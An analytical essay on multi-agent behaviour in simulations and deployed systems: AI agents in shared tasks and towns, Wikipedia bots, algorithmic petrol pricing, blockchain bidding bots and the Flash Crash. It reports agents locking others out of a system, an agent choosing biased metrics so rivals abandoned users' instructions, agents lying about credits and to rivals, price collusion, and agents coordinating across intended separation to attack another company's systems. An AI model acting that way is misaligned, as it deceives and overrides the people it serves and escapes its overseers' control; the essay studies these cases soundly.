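Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of their 120 episodes in a truce, one of four possible endings. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

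More capable models weren't reliably more restrained. In some episodes, agents using Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing on a truce. The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended, so it includes some of these episodes. On a real system, the lockouts might do damage before the agents apologise and restore access.

Even a truce may not give the users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In one case it won, and the others dropped their users' instructions. The users hadn't agreed to be bound by a contest, though it is a sensible way to settle a dispute over something that can't be divided. In many other truces, the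 agents asked a person to step in.

Every episode with a given model began in the same way, so the mixed endings among episodes with the same older model show how much chance can matter. Showing sensitive dependence on starting conditions would require episodes with slightly different instructions. A forecaster could almost always have predicted how a Mythos 5 episode would end, but not whether a lockout would come first.

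### Copies that choose alike

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

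*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) likewise reports that groups of language-model agents tended to produce less varied outcomes than groups of people, and that this happened with more than one model.

When agents are alike, each one is easier to predict. Guessing the most common branch name for every one of the 30 agents would have been right 60% of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. But similarity also makes sudden overload more likely because, as in the El Farol example, demand swings more widely when identical agents all make the same choice, even if average demand stays the same.

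Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

It isn't clear how much of this happened because the agents were alike. An agent may gain by making more requests regardless of what the others do, so a mixture of models might also have flooded the queue. But copies of the same model are more likely to discover the same trick at the same time, which leaves an operator less time to react. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that this would depend on their instructions and their willingness to cooperate. It also expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its test groups, because they will have different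 histories and come from different developers.

Different models can behave differently in the same setting. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game together, and all the groups made bad games. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the instructions, which made little difference even when one agent became chief executive. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but abandoned many conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work.

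### Generosity over generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study of variation between runs. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each round they meet in pairs, and one agent may give part of what it has to the other, which receives twice that amount. The giver can see how the recipient treated its last partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading those of the survivors.

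Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment for ten generations, five times with each of three models. On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, while GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little overall, though in several of their runs cooperation rose and then collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude groups did even better, but Gemini groups did much worse because they punished in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude.

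The five Claude runs also differed from each other.

| Average share given in the first generation | Did cooperation develop? |
|---|---|
| 44% | No |
| 47% | No |
| 50% | Yes |
| 53% | Yes |
| 54% | Yes |

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group will fail if its initial generosity is below some threshold, and describe this as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The scheduler example had such a threshold, so the idea is plausible. But even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs were the two that were initially least generous. The models also sampled their words at random throughout each run, so later chance events might have caused the failures.

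A proper way to test for a threshold would be to save the first generation that gave 47%, run it ten times, then replace one agent and run the modified group another ten times. With 12 agents, replacing one that gave 44% with one that gave 80% would raise the average by three points, to 50%. If the modified group usually succeeded and the original usually failed, that would be evidence for a threshold.

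Cooperation might also have grown because Claude tends to write more generous strategies than the ones it reads. Each generation would then give more even if generosity didn't help agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control in a different experiment. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their instructions, and none knew the payment rules. Each answer earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes were free but each output token cost 1 unit. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded version of a successful agent's. In the control, they replaced agents at random.

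| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise under random replacement wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may favour longer and more accurate answers. Without this control, all of the improvement from 37% to 94% would appear to come from the market.

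Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version of their experiment ten times. Every run with fines ended with more accurate agents than any run with token charges, so the payment rule mattered more than the random differences between starting instructions. Early differences between agents still had lasting effects within a run. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from one original agent. It was possible to predict that accuracy would fall without knowing which agent's descendants would take over.

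### Conventions without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its instructions don't mention a wider group. Populations of 24 agents still came to agree on one name.

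The researchers ran each model 40 times from empty memories, using two names, Q and M. They also started populations that already agreed on one name and added committed agents that always used the other, to find how many it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q | Committed agents that overturn M | Committed agents that overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
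| Llama 2 | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | None needed |

All 40 runs with each model started the same way, so chance during the run must explain why 26 Claude populations ended one way and 14 the other. Forty fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so chance in the early encounters may have almost entirely determined which way a Claude population went.

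Llama 3.1 populations always chose the name M, although a single agent with no memory picked M and Q about equally often. The bias appeared only after agents had met others. An agent that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next 85% of the time. One that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next only 45% of the time. These figures would be equal if the agents had treated the names alike. A developer who tested each agent alone before its first encounter would have missed the bias.

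The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% across the models tested. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%, but no single figure fits all of these models. The Llama 3 tests also used larger populations and shorter memories, so not all of the differences come from the models.

The populations that began in agreement provide a test of path dependence. Without any committed agents, Claude, Llama 2 and Llama 3 populations kept whichever name they started with, but Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M. The starting name therefore determined the outcome for the first three models but not for Llama 3.1, where M has by far the larger basin of attraction. Because the populations started from opposite names, the comparison doesn't show whether tiny differences in starting point would change the outcome.

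Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about this well-known game from their training data. They also argue that part of the game's design makes agreement almost automatic, because agents that match once favour the same name afterwards. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the interesting results are the collective bias and the tipping points. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when they reworded the instructions and replaced the names with random strings. A model could hardly have memorised a preference between two random strings, although it might still have recognised the kind of game.

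### A town where money hardly moves

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents work, shop and run businesses, and the software accounts for every rupee. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, but four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26.

The researchers ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that no agent's rank had changed.

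| Length of run | Correlation between first and last rank | Agents that moved to a different fifth of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 0.752 | 46% |

The longer runs show that agents' positions changed slowly, which explains much of why the starting positions seemed to have fixed the final ones after two weeks. Starting wealth still mattered after 26 weeks, at least in the only run that lasted that long. Fewer agents had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking than the roughly 80% expected if wealth had become unrelated to its starting level.

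An experiment within the runs tested the effect of an early event more directly. On the second day, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the resulting wealth gap was still 96.7% of its original size, whereas under sensitive dependence it would have grown. The gap lasted because the agents kept nearly all the money. They spent only 3% or 4% of it, while people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

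Money that reached businesses didn't spread much either. Raising tourist arrivals twelvefold increased business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages rose by only 3%, which could have been chance, and owners hardly ever changed prices.

In matched runs, Regmi and colleagues also found that the choice of model affected the economy as a whole more than the starting arrangement did. Changing the initial arrangement of agents and places altered wealth inequality by only 0.1%. Replacing the Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and raised the share of agents that moved between fifths of the wealth distribution by 62%. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on wealth, though a small effect could easily go undetected in six pairs of runs.

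### Five towns with the same rules

Differences between models were even larger in simulated towns that made the news in November 2026. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five towns with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. The towns had the same places, roles, tools and rules, which included bans on theft, violence and arson. Agents needed energy to survive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The offence counts for the Grok, Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*.

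| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Thefts, assaults and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |

All the Grok agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they died within a week because they did too little to stay alive.

The Claude town was peaceful but not especially honest. By checking the accounts, researchers found 18 cases in which its agents lied about being short of credits, more than in any other town. The agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which may be another case of copies of the same model making the same choice.

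Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published one run per town. They found that the numbers varied between runs but the general outcome stayed the same. This consistency is evidence that chance wasn't the main cause of the differences between towns. But the towns used different models, which is a large change, so those differences aren't evidence of sensitive dependence, in which a small change leads to a very different outcome.

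The researchers also report that the general outcomes were "essentially fixed" within the first week, and hope that operators could use early warnings to forecast trouble. In the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, however, the outcomes were fixed because everyone had died by then. If repeated runs with a model always end in much the same way, knowing which model is running predicts the outcome as well as a week of observation does. Early data would be more useful for a model whose runs sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, as Vallinder and Hughes's Claude groups did.

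Behaviour in the mixed town is harder to predict from how each model behaves on its own. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no offences in their own town but three in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms around them. The drop for Grok is large enough to take seriously, but three offences in 8,168 actions are weak evidence that the other agents made Claude behave worse.

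Agents running the same model also differed within the mixed town. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences, while the third committed three. The three had different roles and met different agents, and any of them might have had an early quarrel that led to others. Repeatedly restarting the town from a point saved before the first offence would help to show whether the same two agents offended every time.

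## Records of deployed systems: Wikipedia bots, fuel pricing, trading bots and AI agents

Records of deployed systems seldom show what would have happened otherwise, because researchers can't restart an encyclopedia or a fuel market from a saved point as they can a simulated town. But the records cover years of activity by systems whose owners had real work or money at stake. They also avoid a weakness of laboratory studies, where the agents can often tell what the experiment is about. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites a review of 576 social simulations in which models could guess the purpose of the research about 65% of the time. Some of the group behaviour disappeared or reversed when the simulations ran again.

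### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia lets volunteers run *bots*, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links and removing vandalism. Bots with different owners work on the same articles. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often bots undid each other's work in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. They looked for *reverts*, edits that restore an earlier version of a page. Software can find these in any language by checking whether a page's text is identical to an older version.

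The researchers linked 1,549 bots to their owners and kept a running score for each pair of bots. The score rose by one when the first bot reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. A score that only climbs means the first bot keeps reverting the second, while one that moves up and down around zero looks like a conflict that neither bot is winning.

Over a decade on the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots' edits 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for people reverting other people. The bot average was 185 in the Portuguese edition and 24 in the German one. Bots typically took about a month to respond, but they answered a revert with another revert more often than people did, and some exchanges lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even helpful bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had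 no formal way to coordinate.

But the paper also reports that bots edit far more than people and that a smaller share of their edits are reverts, so the averages don't mean that bots are more prone to conflict. Most of the conflict came from bots that maintained links between language editions. A central database took over that job in 2013, and the researchers believed that this had ended the conflict.

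Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that there had been much conflict between bots. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven Wikipedia editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles. Half of the article reverts undid edits that were at least about two months old. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page.

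They then read individual cases to find out what the bots were doing. In one, two bots seemed to conflict over a page that redirects readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A person had renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash, so Xqbot updated the redirect to point to the new title. Seven months later another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to the old title. DarknessBot's edit exactly undid Xqbot's, but both bots were running the same code and doing the same job, so any disagreement was between the two people who renamed the article.

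The largest apparent attack was also planned maintenance. In March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on the English Wikipedia in 20 days. Wikipedia's editors had approved it to remove links that a new central database had made redundant. In other cases, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. If administrators lock a page often, the bots can appear to fight over it for years.

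Geiger and Halfaker classified the rest by searching for more than 60 patterns in the short explanations that bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. At most 4% were conflicts. A narrower count left out routine work and included only cases where the same two bots had clashed more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its revert. This reduced the share to about 0.5%.

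| | Tsvetkova and colleagues | Geiger and Halfaker |
|---|---|---|
| Editions | 13 | 7 |
| Period | About 2001 to 2010 | 2001 to 2016 |
| What counts as answering a revert | Reverting the same bot on any article | Reverting the same bot on the same article |
| Evidence of purpose | None for individual edits | Edit explanations, approvals and discussions |
| Interpretation | Bots often fight | Bots mostly do routine work |

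The two sets of numbers can both be right, partly because they are based on different definitions of an answer. Two bots that repair links across a million articles will sometimes undo each other's old edits. When these reverts are totaled for each pair of bots, they look like a long and even fight, although hardly any of them is answered on the same page.

The two studies also cover different periods. Addbot did its work after the earlier study's data ended, and that work raises the share of routine reverts, so the 95.8% doesn't directly describe Wikipedia's first decade. Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which gave them expert knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for its rules. But Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to link maintenance, and the case of the Japan article dates from 2009.

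Some fights between bots were real. Mathbot kept a list of mathematics articles and wrote its links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a faulty bot, CyberBot II, began deleting parts of references, and AnomieBOT repaired them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. In both cases the owners agreed about what the articles should contain, so the problem was miscoordination, and they fixed it soon after hearing of it. A later dispute about which links belonged on Mathbot's lists was a conflict between people, who settled it after two months and 17,500 words of discussion.

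We therefore can't tell conflict from cooperation using only a log of which program undid which. We also need evidence of what each edit was for. A program's own edit notes may not be enough, because CyberBot II's notes described it as rescuing sources while it was deleting them. An operator who counts how often AI agents overwrite files or cancel jobs will have the same problem. In the token-budget experiment, for example, runs in which agents cancelled other users' jobs often scored higher.

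The English Wikipedia also has more coordination than the first study assumed. A committee approves each bot for a specific task, owners must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. Results from a site with these controls may not apply to networks where anyone can release an agent.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Most of the apparent conflict between Wikipedia bots was cooperation. The concern with pricing software is that sellers who seem to be competing may in effect be cooperating against their customers.

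In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated simple programs that set prices for competing products. The programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most, given the prices in the previous round. They settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to high prices, so the programs had learned to punish price cuts. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, and it was unclear whether anything similar would happen in a market with real customers.

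*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their price changes to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no list of which ones used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that software would affect, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to a rival. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

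Stations choose whether to adopt the software. If a station buys it because it already expects higher profits, a simple comparison will wrongly attribute those profits to the software. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a national head office's decision should depend less on conditions around any one station.

Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that adopting the software raised *margins*, the gap between a station's price and its costs, only at stations with rivals nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if one adopted the software but rose if both did. In an earlier working paper, they put the rise at 28% of the margin, which would be a little over 2 cents a litre on a margin of 8 cents.

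This pattern rules out some harmless explanations. If the software were only better at judging how much drivers would pay, it should have raised margins at stations without rivals too. If it mainly cut a station's costs, margins should have risen even when only one station in a pair adopted it. It seems that margins rose because competition weakened, but the data don't show how it weakened.

The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulation, but fast reactions alone could have the same effect. Suppose two stations each sell 600 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, and one cuts its price by 1 cent with 12 hours left in the day. It wins half of its rival's customers and earns €81 an hour instead of €60, until the rival matches the cut and both earn €54. The cut therefore raises the station's earnings for the day only if the rival takes more than 2 hours 40 minutes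 to match it.

| Rival matches the cut after | Change in profit for the station that cut |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | €36 more |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | None |
| 5 minutes | About €70 less |

A price cut that is profitable when people check rivals' prices a few times a day is unprofitable when software checks them every few minutes, even if neither seller's program has learned anything or was designed to keep prices high.

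Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), raise another possibility in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. If rival stations buy their software from the same supplier, that supplier can coordinate them. Deciding between these explanations would require access to the software, or at least a record of who supplied it to whom.

The field data have other weaknesses. A manager who started changing prices more often by hand could look like an adopter of pricing software. A head office may also change its pricing policy when it buys the software, and using its decision to buy to predict adoption wouldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

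### Language models as sellers

Newer agents don't need long practice to reach high prices. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

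Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. German petrol stations can also see their rivals' prices almost immediately.

Anthropic describes this as collusion, but equal prices aren't enough to prove it. Sellers with the same costs should also end up with equal prices if they compete fiercely, because each undercuts the others until nobody can go lower. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far the matched prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion, though it required a private channel.

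A model's training also affects how it treats competitors. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses in which Claude models lied to rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. A regulator who tested one version of a model for collusion would therefore learn little about the next version.

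### Bots that bid for a place in line

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It grows in blocks of limited size. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, users offered fees to get into the next block, and the operators who assembled blocks usually put the highest bidders first. Going first can be worth a lot of money. If a token costs less on one exchange than on another, whoever trades first takes the profit, and the same trade fails for everyone else.

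In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) documented bots that competed for such trades. Pending transactions were public, so a bot could see a rival's bid and keep replacing its own with a higher one until the next block closed the auction. The researchers called these contests *priority gas auctions* because Ethereum's fees pay for units of computation called gas.

The losing bot usually had to pay too, because its failed transaction still took up space in the block. This can push bids above the value of the trade. Suppose a trade is worth $100 and a failed transaction costs a fifth of its bid. One bot has bid $95 and its rival $105. If the first bot stops, it loses $19, but if it raises its bid to $115 and wins, it loses only $15. Its rival then pays $21 for its failed transaction, so together they spend $136 on a trade worth $100.

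The contests also filled scarce space with failed transactions and drove up fees for users who had no part in the trade. A deal could have avoided this conflict, but the bots were anonymous and easy to replace, so a promise to stay out would have been worth little. Daian and colleagues did find, in their mathematical model, that bots could sustain a cheaper rivalry in which each raises its bids only slightly to avoid setting off a bidding war.

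The waste fell when the auction rules changed. In early 2021, the research group Flashbots introduced a private channel for bots to send sealed bids directly to the operators. A bot paid only if its trade succeeded, and losing bids never reached the blockchain. If two bots bid $90 and $95 for the $100 trade, one now earns $5 and the other loses nothing. Later that year, Ethereum also began setting a minimum fee that rises when blocks are full and falls when they aren't.

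The bots still had the same goals and competed for the same trades, but they no longer crowded out other users with failed attempts, and most of the money went to the operators who controlled the order of transactions. Competition also shifted as bots began passing their trades to specialised firms that assemble whole blocks, and a few of these firms came to produce most blocks. On newer blockchains with very low fees, bots often send many copies of the same trade to raise the chance that one arrives first, much as Anthropic's agents flooded their job queue.

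### The Flash Crash

Bidding wars between bots lasted seconds and mostly hurt the bidders, but on 6 May 2010 trading programs affected a whole market almost as quickly. The main US share index fell about 9% during the day. Several hundred points of that fall came within a few minutes, and the index regained most of them within half an hour.

The two US market regulators published their account that September. They traced the plunge to a fund that was using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price.

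Under that rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program was designed as if high volume meant plenty of buyers, so if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, it would sell about 2,700 a minute instead of 900.

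In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and soon began to rise.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, compared each account's trades on the day of the crash with those of the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. Rules that had worked on ordinary days gave a very different result when a large seller arrived, without any of their programs needing to malfunction.

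The cause is still disputed. The exchange's owner replied to the regulators that the fund's contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. In 2015, US prosecutors blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing, to make selling pressure look greater than it was. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and attributed it to a badly executed large sale in a nervous market.

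These accounts are partly compatible, since one more shock may be enough to disrupt a fragile market. But investigators with a record of every trade still disagreed years later about which shock mattered, and someone watching live would have had about five minutes to work it out.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Agents built on language models have a much shorter history outside the laboratory, and the best-known case involves unplanned cooperation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on separate security tasks and had meant to keep apart contacted one another and together attacked another company's systems.

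METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined the group. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. They also developed rules for when to pause a job and who was responsible for it. Each agent had its own task and score, but some ran experiments that could ruin their chances of completing that task, to get information for the others. METR found that the group reached goals that no agent could have alone, often because of these experiments.

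i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) recounts one of METR's cases. An agent at first questioned whether it was worth giving up the rest of its running time. Others kept urging it to go ahead, and it eventually agreed to an experiment that would effectively end its run.

The report also gives three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The models may give in to repeated requests because developers train them to be agreeable. They may also be influenced by the many human accounts of solidarity and sacrifice in their training data, or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching a common goal. Anderson provides some support for the third explanation, reporting that OpenAI thinks the agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrating agent.

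A simpler explanation is that many of these agents had almost no chance of success, so they gave up very little by helping others. METR found that the agents that looked for help usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Some of the agents that took part in risky experiments believed they had already disqualified themselves. To separate this explanation from real deference, researchers could give agents tasks that the agents expect to complete and see whether they still make the sacrifice.

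The case also provides little evidence about competition for scarce resources, because one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances. The agents' interests were closely aligned, since a trick that worked for one might work for all of them. All the agents also belonged to one company. METR's numbers are estimates because it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

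### The AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which agents from several developers work side by side for months. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky), a review by the project's organisers, covers April to December 2025. Nineteen models took part at various times and worked on 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. Each agent had its own computer and internet access, and all shared a group chat. By mid-2026 the village had grown from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight, according to *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026).

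The invented list of 93 contacts described earlier comes from this village. The group lost more than eight hours to it, and the organisers later removed OpenAI's o3, the model that had started it, after months of similar episodes. In another case, sharing information helped agents that were supposed to be rivals. In a contest to complete the most computer games in a week, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stayed with the first game they had picked.

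The village's agents also used up outsiders' attention. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects. Most contained false claims, such as claims of partnerships with charities, and only dozens reached anyone. Later, some people who received unrequested thank-you messages regarded them as spam. A recipient's attention is a shared resource for everyone who writes to that person, and the agents lost nothing by using it. In response, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

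Problems can also outlast the session in which they began. Kozobarich explains that after every 40 actions, an agent must decide what to add to its memory, which it shortens when it grows too long. Agents tend to lose doubts in this process but keep conclusions. An agent may read that it has already checked something and pass this on to others as a fact. The agents also write guides for newcomers but don't direct newcomers to them, so later agents learn the same lessons again.

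This could produce path dependence, but nobody can confirm it from the village, which had only one copy of each model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of errors in its memory and came to attribute its own misplaced clicks to faulty software. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same. She describes the village's events as proof that certain behaviour can occur, and Kozobarich compares the village to a field site. In a few trials, a single agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole village, which suggests that the group gained little from its size.

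### What nobody writes down

People investigate agents when something goes wrong, but seldom when many agents share a system without trouble. Anderson's post, for example, draws four lessons about groups of agents from three prominent incidents, all of which involved attacks on other people's systems. Such a collection can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the post would be the same whether the three incidents came from a thousand deployments or ten million.

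The OpenAI case partly shows what is missing. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the group were a small minority. They were also unusual, since most of them had started looking for a way to cheat before they found the others.

Wikipedia's records avoid this problem because they include every edit. Between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles reverted another bot. If about 0.5% of those reverts were conflicts, roughly one in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits to articles was part of a conflict. If the share was 4%, the cautious upper limit, the figure is still only one in 2,500 to 5,000. Similarly, Kirilenko and colleagues could tell that high-frequency traders had behaved as usual during the crash only because they also had data from three uneventful days.

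Harm can also go unnoticed. No driver would have reported an incident because petrol cost 2 cents more, and researchers took years to connect the higher margins to software. Known incidents therefore probably exaggerate how often agents clash openly, but may understate how often they cooperate at someone else's expense.

Huxiu describes a rare record of agents with separate owners that mostly got along. In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent. Over four weeks, the agents helped them find events and people to meet. They compared their owners' interests, found 9,688 possible matches and recommended 572 meetings, of which the residents accepted 147. The agents also wrote 469 public forum posts and drafted a charter for themselves. However, one account posed as several different people, some agents made up details in their owners' introductions,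 and a plan to sell material from the forum led to an argument. The agents had little to compete for, and meetings took place only if both people agreed.
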